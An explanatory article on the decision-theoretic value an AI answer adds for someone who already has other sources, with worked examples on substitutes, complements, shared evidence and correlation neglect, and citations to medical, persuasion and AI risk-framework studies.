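# The marginal value of an AI answer to someone who has other sources of information

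## What is an AI answer worth to someone who has other sources?

In decision theory, the value of information is how much it improves someone's choices. A rain forecast is valuable to a farmer who would harvest early because of it, but has no value to one whose crop is already in the barn. The same applies to an answer from an AI model such as ChatGPT or Claude. Most people who ask a model a question could also search the web, open a textbook, call someone who knows, or ask a different model, and they would have made a decision based on those sources. The marginal value of the AI answer is how much it improves on that decision, which can be far less than the answer's accuracy suggests.

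The idea is older than modern AI. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out the value of sample data for business and statistical decisions in their 1961 book *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*. Ronald Howard set out a general version in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*, which priced information by what a decision-maker should be willing to pay for it.

### Decision problems, sources and the value of information

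A decision problem is a choice among actions whose payoffs depend on a fact the chooser does not know for certain. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella without knowing if it will rain. Getting caught in the rain without it is a loss of 100, carrying it on a dry day is a loss of 50, and the other two combinations lose nothing. Carrying the umbrella minimizes the expected loss when the chance of rain is above one in three, the point at which both choices lose about 33 on average.

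A source, or signal, is anything whose content is statistically related to the unknown fact. In the umbrella example, the temperature, the cloud cover, a forecaster's probability and the sight of other people carrying umbrellas are all sources. An AI answer is also a source in this sense.

To get the value of information of a source S, written v(S), imagine facing the same problem twice. The first time there is no source, and the best available move is whichever single action does best given the general odds. The second time the chooser sees S first and picks the best action in light of it. Then

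v(S) = (best expected payoff with S) − (best expected payoff with no source).

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the same quantity in terms of losses avoided. The definition assumes the best possible use of the source, so v(S) is the most anyone could gain from it.

v(S) depends on the decision as much as on the source. If the task is to estimate a number and the penalty is the squared error, v(S) is the average fall in the variance of the unknown number. If the task is to put a probability on a yes-or-no question under a logarithmic penalty, v(S) is the mutual information between source and fact, the standard measure of how much one reveals about the other. For the person with the umbrella, a forecast that always puts the chance of rain between 40% and 80% is worth nothing, even if it is an excellent forecast, because every probability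 in that range is above one in three and they would take the umbrella anyway.

### The marginal value, with numbers

Now suppose the chooser already holds some information H and is thinking about adding an AI answer A. The marginal value of the answer is

v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H),

where v(A,H) is the value of having both. H is the baseline: the set of sources the recipient has when the AI answer is absent. With an empty baseline, the marginal value is simply v(A).

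Suppose someone must choose between two options, one right and one wrong, with no reason beforehand to favour either. The right choice is worth 100 and the wrong one 0, so a guess is worth 50 on average. A search result points to the right option 70% of the time, and an AI answer does so 80% of the time, independently of whether the search result is right. Someone with only the search result follows it and expects 70, which is 20 more than a guess, so v(H) is 20. Someone with only the AI answer expects 80, so v(A) is 30.

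Someone who has both will find, over 100 such decisions, the following:

| Search result | AI answer | Cases in 100 | Right choices with search alone | Right choices with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 70 | 80 |

The last column follows from what the recipient should do when the sources disagree. They disagree in 38 cases, and the AI answer is right in 24 of those, or 63%. So the recipient goes with the AI answer at every disagreement and is right 80 times, for an expected payoff of 80. The two sources together are worth 30 and the search result alone is worth 20, so v(A|H) is 10, a third of the 30 that the AI answer is worth to someone with no other source.

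The 10 is a net figure. The AI answer rescues 24 decisions that the search result would have got wrong and spoils 14 that it would have got right. In the 62 cases where the two agree, the recipient has good reason to be more confident, since the shared verdict is right about 90% of the time. That confidence earns nothing here, because the action is the same as it would have been anyway. (In a problem where one action makes sense only for someone who is nearly certain, it could earn a great deal.)

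The order also matters. Someone who asked the AI first would gain nothing from the search, because no search result of this quality should change their mind.

### Why it cannot be negative for a perfect user

An AI answer cannot, on average, make someone worse off if they use information perfectly. Such a person knows how reliable each source is and how the sources' errors are correlated, updates on the sources correctly, and then takes the best action. As Amin and colleagues point out, this person can always ignore a source and act as before.

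The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs it and traces its ancestry through Raiffa and Schlaifer to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. The core is one inequality. Let f(j,k) be the contribution to expected payoff of taking action j in the cases where the new source turns out to read k. Someone who decides before looking must pick one action for all the readings, and gets the largest total that any one action can achieve. Someone who looks first can pick the best action separately for each reading. A sum of separate maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums:

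Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k).

The two sides are equal when the same action is best for every possible reading from the source, as with the umbrella and the 40-to-80% forecast. The argument holds for any starting beliefs, including those of a person who has already seen H, so v(A|H) is zero or more.

Good's theorem is about averages, so it is consistent with the 14 spoiled decisions in the table. It also assumes that the information is free and that the person has exact probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that the result does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who can say only that the chance of rain is between 30% and 60%.

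The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that people make perfect use of the information they have. Amin and colleagues prove that, for a family of loss functions that includes squared error, the benefit a person gets from AI assistance equals v(A|H) minus the average distance between the person's decision and the best decision available from the same information. If that distance is larger than v(A|H), the person would have done better without the AI. Imperfect use also reduces the benefit in the running example, where a recipient who tosses a coin whenever search and AI disagree is right 75 times in 100 and gets only half of the available gain.

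### What a benchmark score leaves out

AI developers usually report a model's quality as its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that the model answers alone. A rising score is evidence that v(A), the value of the answer by itself, is rising. But someone who already has other information, H, gains v(A|H), the value the answer adds to H, which may not rise when v(A) does.

In the running example, suppose a developer improves a weak model from 60% accuracy to 70%. Its standalone value doubles from 10 to 20, but its value to someone with the 70% search result stays at zero, since there is never a reason to overrule the search for a source that is no more accurate. A further improvement from 80% to 90% would raise both values by 10. The benchmark score rises by ten points in either case. Amin and colleagues make the same point in general terms, that a model can score higher by getting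 better at things its users already know.

A large medical trial shows that people using a model can do much worse than the model does alone, though the trial does not isolate the marginal value of the model's answers. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked which conditions might be involved and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants consulted one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the scenarios directly, but participants using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were about 1.8 times those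 of the participants using models, and the groups did not differ significantly on what to do next.

Much of the loss occurred in communication between the person and the model. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, so these participants received worse answers than the ones the benchmark measures. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but participants often left it out of their final answer.

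The trial comes closer to replacing one source with another than to adding one, and a replacement can leave even a perfect user worse off, so the result doesn't show that v(A|H) is negative. The models are also more than two years old, and results of this kind vary a lot with who is asking. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with a language model got 77.5% of diagnoses right, against 32.4% for those without. Medical students probably know better than most people which symptoms to mention. How much of that 45-point gap is marginal value depends on which sources the control group could use, since any source looks more valuable when compared with unaided memory.

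### Who relies on this quantity

The most common use of marginal value is to decide whether to consult an AI at all. In the running example, someone with no other source should be willing to give up to 30 in money or trouble for the answer, while someone who has already done the search should be willing to give no more than 10.

AI developers use the same comparison to judge misuse, except that a would-be attacker's gain from a model counts as a loss to everyone else. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into risk tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The bottom tier includes models that offer "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines". A model reaches the next tier if it can give novices meaningful help towards making known biological or chemical threats, beyond what they would get from unlimited access to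 the tools available in 2021. That additional help is v(A|H), where H is the tools of 2021.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the same baseline. It places a capability among the most closely watched risks only if, among other things, the harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way with existing tools and no frontier AI. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" in biological and chemical risk, the level that corresponds to meaningful help for novices. That label is weaker evidence of such help than it may sound, because OpenAI has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were.

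Anthropic, which makes Claude, compares against a different year. One threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns models that let a well-funded team develop novel biological or chemical weapons when it would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means.

The choice of baseline year affects the result. If the search result in the running example is replaced with an older chatbot that is right 75% of the time, again with independent errors, the same new model's answer is worth 5 instead of 10. A claim that a model adds little is therefore incomplete without a baseline, and two companies could correctly report different marginal risks for identical systems.

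An argument about power also relies on marginal value. It holds that an AI that only answers questions, and cannot act in the world itself, has limited influence over people. Because they can ask elsewhere, it can move their decisions only as far as its answers improve on the alternatives. The argument's weak point is that marginal value measures how much better decisions get, not how many of them change. In the table, the recipient gains only 10, even though the AI answer overturns the search result in 38 cases out of 100, 14 of them for the worse.

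Persuasion experiments suggest that an AI can shift people's opinions through conversation alone. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for a set position. GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points further in conversation than with a fixed written message, and GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points further. Those were gains of 41% and 52% over the written message, so a conversation shifted opinions by about ten points in total. The participants had presumably met other views on these issues before, but nobody argued the other side during the conversation.

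## When do other sources make the answer worth less, and when worth more?

In the running example, a search result cuts the value of the AI answer from 30 to 10. Other sources can also raise its value. An AI's explanation of units and reference ranges is worth more to someone with a lab report they cannot interpret than to someone with no lab report. Two sources are substitutes if each is worth less once the other is available, and complements if each is worth more.

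### Definitions that cover every decision

Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2010), in *When Are Signals Complements or Substitutes?*, put this into inequalities. Sources A and H are substitutes if, in every decision problem,

v(A) ≥ v(A,H) − v(H),

and complements if, in every decision problem,

v(A) ≤ v(A,H) − v(H).

The right-hand side is the marginal value, v(A|H). Swapping A and H gives an equivalent pair of inequalities, because both pairs reduce to comparing v(A) + v(H) with v(A,H). The two sources therefore change each other's value in the same direction and by the same amount. In the running example, each lowers the other's value by 20.

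An equivalent test lets someone choose between two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives them either A or H, and the second gives them both or neither. The sources are substitutes if people prefer the either-or gamble whatever decision they face, and complements if they always prefer the both-or-neither gamble. For the choice in the running example, the either-or gamble is worth 75 on average (halfway between 70 and 80) and the both-or-neither gamble is worth 65 (halfway between 80 and 50).

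The paper's example of substitutes is a pair of advisers who work from the same material and give exactly the same advice. Either is useful alone, and whoever has heard one gains nothing from the other. (A second AI model that always repeats the first is in the same position.)

An enemy's encrypted messages and the key to their code are complements. Each is worthless without the other, but together they could be worth a lot.

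A weather forecast and the forecaster's record are also complements. The record is useless on its own, but someone who has heard the forecast can use the record to judge how far to trust it. This case is more fragile than the code. Suppose the record carries a little information about the weather itself, perhaps because the best forecasters work in rainy places. Then the record alone has some value to a person who is almost exactly undecided about taking an umbrella. If the forecast is strong enough to settle that decision whatever the record shows, the record adds nothing to the forecast. The two are then not complements for that decision, so they fail a test that requires them to be complements for every decision.

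### Meaning reversal

Unlike the key to a code, most sources people consult are informative by themselves. Börgers and colleagues solve the simplest case of this kind, in which the unknown fact has two possible values and each source has two possible readings. The two sources are complementary in every decision if and only if they show what they call meaning reversal. This happens when one reading from each source would make a conclusion more likely if seen alone, but seeing both readings makes it no more likely than it was at the start.

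Their example, from a 1993 paper by James Dow and Gary Gorton, involves a technology company and two analysts. One analyst finds out whether the company's new technology will work, and the other whether its lead engineer will leave to start a rival. The outlook is good if the technology works and the engineer stays. It is also good if the technology fails and the engineer leaves, because the company then keeps its dominant position. The outlook is bad in the other two cases, because either a rival gets a promising technology or the company keeps spending money on one that won't work.

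Suppose there is a 40% chance that the technology works and, independently, a 40% chance that the engineer stays. The outlook is good in 52 cases out of 100 (16 where the technology works and the engineer stays, and 36 where it fails and the engineer leaves). An investor who learns only that the technology works should become more pessimistic, since the engineer will probably leave and take it along, and the chance of a good outlook drops to 40%. Learning only that the engineer stays has the same effect. Learning both raises the chance to 100%. If the investor earns 100 for predicting the outlook correctly, the expected payoff is 52 with no analyst, 60 with either one and 100 with both. Each analyst therefore adds 8 alone, but 40 if the investor already has the other.

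The useful information here is whether the two reports match. *Structure and Design of Informational Substitutes* (Anunrojwong, 2018) shows that this is typical. The sources that are complements in every decision are variants of "exclusive or", a logical operation that depends only on whether its two inputs differ.

Ordinary sources rarely behave like this. When the search result and the AI answer in the running example agree, they are right about 90% of the time, so agreement strengthens the conclusion instead of reversing it. The two sources therefore can't be complements for every decision. They can't be substitutes for every decision either, because substitutes must meet an equally strict condition. Once a person has seen the strongest single piece of evidence either source can give, the other source must add nothing. Here that evidence is the AI answer, at 80%, and an agreeing search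 result raises the figure to 90%. Börgers and colleagues note that an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities is enough to stop a pair of this kind from being substitutes. They find it surprising that complements are more robust to such changes. But many pairs, probably including most that an AI user would have, are neither complements nor substitutes for every decision.

### One decision at a time

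In practice, it makes more sense to fix the decision first. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) defines substitutes as sources with diminishing marginal value in a given decision, so the more someone has, the less the next one adds. For a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are probably substitutes. Temperature and dew point (the temperature at which moisture condenses out of the air) are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close, and the commuter can't tell that from either number alone. For a commuter choosing how warmly to dress, the same two numbers may be substitutes.

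The running example can switch in the same way when the payoffs change. The search result is still right 70% of the time and the AI answer 80%, but now the right choice earns 100, the wrong one loses 600, and doing nothing earns 0. Acting makes sense only for someone who is at least 86% sure. Neither source alone makes the recipient that sure, so v(A) and v(H) are both zero. When the two agree, which happens in 62 cases out of 100, confidence reaches 90% and the recipient acts. They are right 56 times and wrong 6 times, for a total of 5,600 − 3,600 = 2,000, or 20 per decision across all 100 cases. So the AI answer, worth nothing alone, is worth 20 to someone who has the search result. Chen and Waggoner use this kind of construction to show that sources that are substitutes in every decision must be close to trivial, like the two advisers with the same files.

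The value of agreement also depends on whether the sources tend to be wrong at the same time. In *A Note on Complementary and Choice of Information*, Chopra (2025) argues that the definition of Börgers and colleagues is too narrow, using the example of two medical tests that are never both wrong. A doctor can be certain when the tests agree, so they seem as complementary as information can get, yet there is no meaning reversal. Chopra proposes comparing a source with an equally accurate one whose errors are independent. If the search result and the AI answer were never both wrong, they would agree in 50 cases out of 100 and be right in all of them. Together they would be worth 50 instead of 20 in the high-stakes decision, but still 30 in the original decision, where agreement changes nothing. So two AI models with the same benchmark score can differ in value to the same person, depending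 on how often they are wrong in the same cases as that person's other sources.

### More sources of the same quality

The stakes are again the original ones, but the recipient now has more than one search result. Each result is right 70% of the time, and all errors are independent.

With two results, both are right in 49 cases out of 100, both are wrong in 9, and they disagree in 42. If the recipient tosses a coin when they disagree, the recipient is right in 49 + 21 = 70 cases, no better than with one result. With an AI answer as well, the recipient should still follow the two results when they agree, because agreeing results are right 84% of the time and the AI only 80%. When the results disagree, the recipient should follow the AI, which is right in 80% of those 42 cases, or 33.6. The total is then 49 + 33.6 = 82.6, so the AI answer is worth 12.6 more correct decisions per 100 cases.

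With three results, all three are right in 34.3 of 100 cases and all three are wrong in 2.7. They split two to one in the other 63, and the majority is right in 44.1 of those. Without the AI, the recipient follows the majority and is right in 34.3 + 44.1 = 78.4 cases. With the AI, the recipient still follows the three results when they agree, but follows the AI answer when they split, because a two-to-one majority is only as strong as a single 70% result and the AI is right 80% of the time. The recipient is then right in 34.3 + 80% of 63, or 84.7 cases, so the AI answer adds 6.3 correct answers per 100 cases.

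| Search results in hand | Right choices without the AI, per 100 | Right choices with the AI, per 100 | Value of the AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| One | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| Two, independent | 70 | 82.6 | 12.6 |
| Three, independent | 78.4 | 84.7 | 6.3 |
| Three, all copies of one | 70 | 80 | 10 |

The value zigzags because an even number of results can tie and an odd number can't. The AI answer is worth 30 to someone whose results are tied, 10 if they lean one way by one result, and nothing if they lean by two or more. Two results tie in 42% of cases, so the answer is worth 42% of 30, or 12.6, on average. Three results lean by exactly one in 63% of cases, which makes it worth 63% of 10, or 6.3. The same calculation gives 7.9 for four results and 4.4 for five.

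In the last row, the recipient has found three websites that all reprint one article, so the AI answer is worth as much as it was with one website. A long list of alternative sources is therefore weak evidence that an AI answer adds little. The answer's value depends more on how much separate evidence the list contains and how much of the AI's own evidence is already on it (a share known as the overlap coefficient).

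*All Substitution Is Local* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves a general rule that explains the rise from 10 to 12.6. When sources have independent errors, one source can make another worth less only if at least one of the first source's possible results would change the decision by itself. For someone who has one 70% result, a second can at most cancel it and leave them indifferent. This never gives them a reason to switch, so the second result cannot make the AI answer worth less. A third result can break a tie between the first two, and it does make the AI answer worth less.

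Whether one source can substitute for another also depends on which options each helps a person choose between. Shah and colleagues describe a problem with one safe action and two risky ones, each suited to a different state of the world. For a person torn between the two risky actions, both sources help with that choice, and seeing one cuts the value of the other from 2.5 to about 0.09. For a person who leans toward the safe action, one source bears mainly on whether to switch to the first risky action, and the other on whether to switch to the second. Seeing one source then makes the other 2.25 times as valuable, even though either could change the decision alone.

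### A rare disease

The gap between v(A) and v(A|H) can be large in medical diagnosis. In a hypothetical case from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and falsely flag 1% of healthy people, and their errors are independent.

Out of 100,000 people, 100 have the disease. The doctor flags 70 of them and 999 of the 99,900 healthy people, so a person the doctor flags has a 6.5% chance of having the disease (70/1,069). The same is true of a person the AI flags. Both flag the same 49 sick people (70% of 70) and about 10 of the same healthy people (1% of 999), so a person with two flags has an 83.1% chance of having the disease (49/59).

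If the treatment is so dangerous that it makes sense only when a patient is more than 50% likely to need it, neither the doctor alone nor the AI alone ever leads to treatment, so each alone is worth nothing. Together they lead to treatment for 59 people, 49 of whom need it. Amin and colleagues use this case to illustrate a general result, that the ratio of v(A|H) to v(A) can take any value from zero upwards.

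The same doctor and AI become substitutes if the decision is whether to order a follow-up scan instead of whether to treat. Suppose that finding one case justifies up to 99 unnecessary scans. A scan is then worthwhile for anyone with at least a 1% chance of having the disease, so a flag from either source is enough to order one. Measured in unnecessary scans, one source alone is worth 70 × 99 − 999 = 5,931. At least one of the two flags 91 of the sick and 1,988 of the healthy, so together they are worth 91 × 99 − 1,988 = 7,021. The AI is therefore worth 5,931 to someone without a doctor and 7,021 − 5,931 = 1,090 to someone with one.

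The jump to 83.1% also depends heavily on the assumption that the AI and the doctor make independent errors. That may be optimistic, since a condition that mimics the disease could fool both. If they read the same X-ray and misread the same shadows, they flag the same patients, and the second flag leaves the probability at 6.5%. Amin and colleagues give the shared X-ray as the opposite extreme, where the AI is useful to a layperson but adds almost nothing for the expert.

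### Answers that repeat a page and answers that make it usable

An AI answer that restates a web page is a substitute for that page, so it adds little for someone who has already read and understood the page.

An AI answer that explains the page is more like the key to a code, because a page of technical notation is like an encrypted message to someone who does not know the notation. The definition of v assumes that people make perfect use of their sources, and a perfect user would hardly need an explanation. The definition can still account for the explanation's value if H includes only what the recipient can read.

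Suppose a page uses one of two symbols to mark the better of two options, and is right 90% of the time. A reader who has no idea which symbol stands for which option gains nothing from the page alone and is right 50% of the time. An AI answer that only explains the symbols is also worth nothing alone. With both, the reader is right 90% of the time, so the explanation adds 40 correct choices per 100 for a reader who has the page. A reader who can guess the notation correctly 70% of the time is right in 66 cases out of 100 without help (63 where the guess and the page are both right, and 3 where both are wrong), so the explanation adds 24. An expert who already knows the notation gains nothing. If the page goes offline, the explanation is worth nothing to any of these readers.

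Checking a page is like looking up the forecaster's record. Suppose the 70% search result comes from a mix of pages, half of them right 90% of the time and half no better than a coin toss, and the AI can tell which kind it is. With the original stakes, the AI's check is worth nothing, because the recipient may as well follow the page either way. With the high stakes, the recipient can act only on the good pages, gaining an average of 90 − 60 = 30 each time. Half the pages are good, so the check is worth 15 per decision, but it would be worth nothing without the page.

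An answer can also combine pages that nobody has read together. In the 1980s the information scientist Don Swanson showed that this can produce new medical hypotheses. *Towards an explanatory and computational theory of scientific discovery* (2009) describes his method, which was to find papers connecting A with B and others connecting B with C when nobody had yet connected A with C. Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of blood flow to the fingers and toes, and magnesium to migraine. *The algebra and machine representation of statistical models* (2020) reports that the magnesium and migraine literatures had little direct overlap, but that Swanson found eleven topics that might connect them, including epilepsy and platelet aggregation. He did this by hand with an ordinary medical search engine. Every paper was available to anyone with a library, but neither literature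 alone gave much reason to suspect the link. The result was a hypothesis, so its value depended on experts testing it.

There is some direct evidence that AI can make existing text easier to use. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) reports a randomized study by Google with 4,563 participants and 31 texts, from biomedical papers to law and finance. People who read a version simplified by a language model scored 3.9 percentage points higher on comprehension questions than people who read the original, whether or not they could look back at the text. The method aimed to preserve as much content as possible, so the gain presumably comes from clearer wording. The gain is small, and it is only a rough guide to how well AI answers complement other sources, because participants read the simplified text in place of the original rather than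 alongside it.

Many real answers do several of these things at once. Chen and Waggoner describe two sources that each contain a copy of the same fact plus half of a code. The copied facts are substitutes and the code halves are complements, and a slight change in what the decision-maker cares about is enough to switch the pair as a whole from one to the other. An AI answer is a similar mixture if it repeats most of a manual but also clears up the one step its reader could not follow. Judging that answer by how much of its text is already public would miss the value of the explanation.

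An AI answer that complements another source adds its extra value only if the recipient then uses that source, and AI advice can reduce the incentive to do so. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a person who receives AI advice and then decides how much further to investigate. They judge only the quality of the final decision, not the effort saved. If the unknown fact has two possible values, the advice never makes decisions worse on average, but with three it can. In their example, a treatment helps severe cases a lot and low-risk cases a little, but harms patients with a contraindication, who make up 60% of the total. Without the AI, the doctor runs tests before deciding. AI advice can make the doctor confident enough to skip tests that would have improved the decision.

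The doctor in this model reasons correctly, and skips the tests because they no longer seem worth their cost. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which takes the recipient's other sources as fixed, but here the advice changes which sources the doctor consults. Chen and colleagues prove that wherever harmful advice is possible, there is a way to make advice steadily more informative that worsens decisions before it improves them.

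## How much is left when the AI and the recipient rely on the same evidence?

Someone who asks an AI model about a rash may have already read some of the health websites that the answer draws on, so only part of the answer is new to them. In Amin and colleagues' model of this situation, an answer can lose most of its value even when a fair amount of its evidence is new, and it can do harm if the recipient mistakes the shared evidence for independent confirmation.

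### A pool of cues

Suppose someone has to estimate a number, such as the price a house will fetch, and the penalty is the squared error. In the model, the available evidence is a pool of cues, which for a house might include nearby sales or the state of the roof. Each cue equals the true number plus noise that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and is independent of the noise in the other cues.

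The precision of a cue, or piece of evidence, is one divided by the variance of its noise. Precisions of independent cues add up, so ten cues with a precision of 0.01 each have a combined precision of 0.1. The person's belief before seeing any cues also has a precision, τ_0. The best estimate from cues with combined precision τ has an expected squared error of 1/(τ_0 + τ).

The recipient holds some of the cues, and their average is H, with precision τ_H. The AI answer A is the average of the cues available to the AI, with precision τ_A. Some cues may be in both sets. The overlap coefficient is

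λ = (cues that both have) / (cues that the AI has).

If the cues differ in quality, the definition still works with each cue weighted by its precision.

Suppose the recipient has 100 cues, the AI has 50, and they share 40. λ measures how much of the AI's answer is based on evidence the recipient already has, so it is 40/50, or 0.8. The AI has 40% of the recipient's evidence, but that doesn't affect λ.

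### What the new part is worth

The AI answer can be split into a part that follows H and a part N whose noise is unrelated to the noise in H:

A = λH + (1 − λ)N.

The noise in A has a variance of 1/τ_A, and λH accounts for λ²/τ_H of it. The remainder is the variance of (1 − λ)N. Dividing it by (1 − λ)² gives the variance of N, so the precision of N is

τ_N = (1 − λ)² / (1/τ_A − λ²/τ_H).

Anyone who knows H, A and λ can calculate N. Having the AI answer on top of H is therefore equivalent to having one more independent source with precision τ_N, and

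v(A|H) = 1/(τ_0 + τ_H) − 1/(τ_0 + τ_H + τ_N).

Suppose each cue has a precision of 0.01, so τ_H is 1 and τ_A is 0.5. Suppose also that τ_0 is 1. Someone with no other source starts with an expected squared error of 1. The AI answer reduces it to 1/1.5, or 0.667, so v(A) is 0.333.

Before the AI answers, the recipient with 100 cues has an error of 1/2, or 0.500. If all 50 of the AI's cues were new, τ_N would be 0.5 and the error would fall to 1/2.5, or 0.400, so the answer would be worth 0.100. With λ at 0.8, τ_N is 0.04/1.36, or about 0.029, so the error falls only to 0.493 and the answer is worth about 0.007.

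A fifth of the AI's evidence is new in this case, but the answer is worth only 7% of what it would be worth if all the evidence were new. This is because the AI reports a single average, so the recipient can't cleanly separate the ten new cues from the forty familiar ones. If the AI reported the ten new cues by themselves, their combined precision of 0.1 would reduce the error to 1/2.1, or 0.476. The answer would then be worth 0.024, more than three times as much as the single average.

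### Why better models may overlap just as much

Amin and colleagues argue that λ should stay roughly constant across generations of AI models, as long as the models keep drawing on the same kind of material, such as web text. They assume that the AI's cues are a random sample from the pool it can access, and that a better model has a larger sample. The share of cues that the recipient already has is about the same in a random sample of any size as in the whole pool, so λ stays close to that share.

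Suppose an AI can access 125 cues, including all 100 that the recipient has. If it uses 50 of the 125, it shares about 40 with the recipient. If it uses 100, it shares about 80, and if it uses all 125, it shares 100. In each case, the recipient already has about 80% of the cues the AI uses.

The answer's value to this recipient still rises with the number of cues the model uses, from 0.007 with 50 cues to 0.026 with 100 and 0.056 with all 125. For someone with no other source, the corresponding values are 0.333, 0.500 and 0.556. Even when the model uses every cue, its answer is worth only about a tenth as much to this recipient as to someone with no other source.

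λ would change if the AI gained access to a different pool, for example through a camera, a new sensor or private records. It would also change if the recipient started looking at different things. A doctor who leaves the scan to the AI and spends the time talking to the patient lowers the overlap without any change to the AI.

The assumption of random sampling is the weakest part of this argument. A model may learn widely repeated facts first, and those are the facts its users are most likely to know. In that case λ would start high and fall as models improved.

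The few available measurements are consistent with that, but they are weak evidence. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, estimates the overlap, λ, from ChatBench, a dataset in which crowd workers answered multiple-choice questions alone, then answered again after seeing an answer from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The estimated overlap was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. The two models come from different companies and have different training data, so this is not a clean comparison of an older model with a newer one.

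λ depended more on the subject than on the model. Across both models, it was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning, all far below the 0.8 in the worked case. An overlap of 0.8 is more plausible for a specialist who has studied the same documents or images as the AI than for a crowd worker answering an exam question.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The analysis so far has been for a recipient who knows λ and corrects for it. A recipient who doesn't may treat the AI answer as a second opinion based on separate evidence, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

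Amin and colleagues model someone who knows how precise each source is, but takes the noise in H and the noise in A to be unrelated. This person averages three things, weighting each by its precision: the initial estimate μ_0, the cues already in hand, and the AI answer. With T standing for τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A, their estimate is

(τ_0μ_0 + τ_H H + τ_A A) / T.

If the three errors really were unrelated, they would contribute τ_0/T², τ_H/T² and τ_A/T² to the expected squared error, which add up to 1/T. But the errors in H and A have a covariance of λ/τ_H, because some of the noise is the same noise. That adds twice the product of the two weights and the covariance, or 2 × (τ_H/T) × (τ_A/T) × (λ/τ_H). The expected squared error is therefore

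1/T + 2λτ_A/T².

In the worked case T is 2.5, so the AI's answer raises this person's error from 0.500 to 0.400 + 0.128 = 0.528. The same answer would slightly help a perfect user.

| Overlap, λ | Error with perfect use | Change from 0.500 | Error with correlation neglect | Change from 0.500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | −0.100 | 0.400 | −0.100 |
| 0.25 | 0.437 | −0.063 | 0.440 | −0.060 |
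| 0.5 | 0.467 | −0.033 | 0.480 | −0.020 |
| 0.8 | 0.493 | −0.007 | 0.528 | +0.028 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.560 | +0.060 |

Correlation neglect loses very little of the possible gain when the overlap is small. At λ = 0.25, the loss is 0.003 out of a possible 0.063. When the overlap is high, almost no gain is possible, and there is a lot of shared evidence to double-count.

Comparing the error with 1/(τ_0 + τ_H), the error without the AI, gives a simple condition. The answer helps a person who neglects correlation if and only if

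τ_A > (2λ − 1)(τ_0 + τ_H).

When λ is below 1/2, the right-hand side is negative and any AI helps. When λ is above 1/2, a weak enough AI does harm. (The AI in the table has a precision of 0.5, which is enough to help until λ reaches 0.625.)

Improving a weak AI can increase the recipient's error before reducing it. With λ at 0.8, the error rises from 0.500 to a peak of 0.528 when τ_A is about 0.46, and it doesn't return to 0.500 until τ_A reaches 1.2, which corresponds to 120 of the 125 cues in the pool. By then the AI's own estimate is better than the recipient's, with or without the AI's help. At this overlap, the person and the AI together never outperform the better of the two alone, regardless of the AI's quality.

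### Do people make this mistake?

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) provides the best-known laboratory evidence. Participants estimated how many items were in an imaginary container, using estimates from four computers with independent errors. One group saw the four estimates directly. The other group saw computer A's estimate and three averages, each combining computer A's estimate with that of one other computer. The instructions explained how the averages were made, and participants could recover the four original estimates with simple arithmetic. Someone who instead averages the four numbers on the screen gives computer A a weight of 62.5% rather than 25%.

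In one task the true number was 46,422, but computer A's estimate was about 12,300. The four original estimates had a mean of about 38,900, and the four displayed averages had a mean of about 25,600. The median answer was 38,886 among participants who saw the original estimates and 32,000 among those who saw the averages.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant on a scale where 0 means full correction for the shared estimate and 1 means no correction. The median was 0.68 among the 47 participants who saw the averages and 0.05 among the 47 who saw the original estimates. Tripling the payments hardly changed the median for those who saw averages (0.65), and participants didn't improve over the ten tasks. In another version, participants traded assets worth the unknown number and learned the true value after every round. The median among those with overlapping information was still 0.69.

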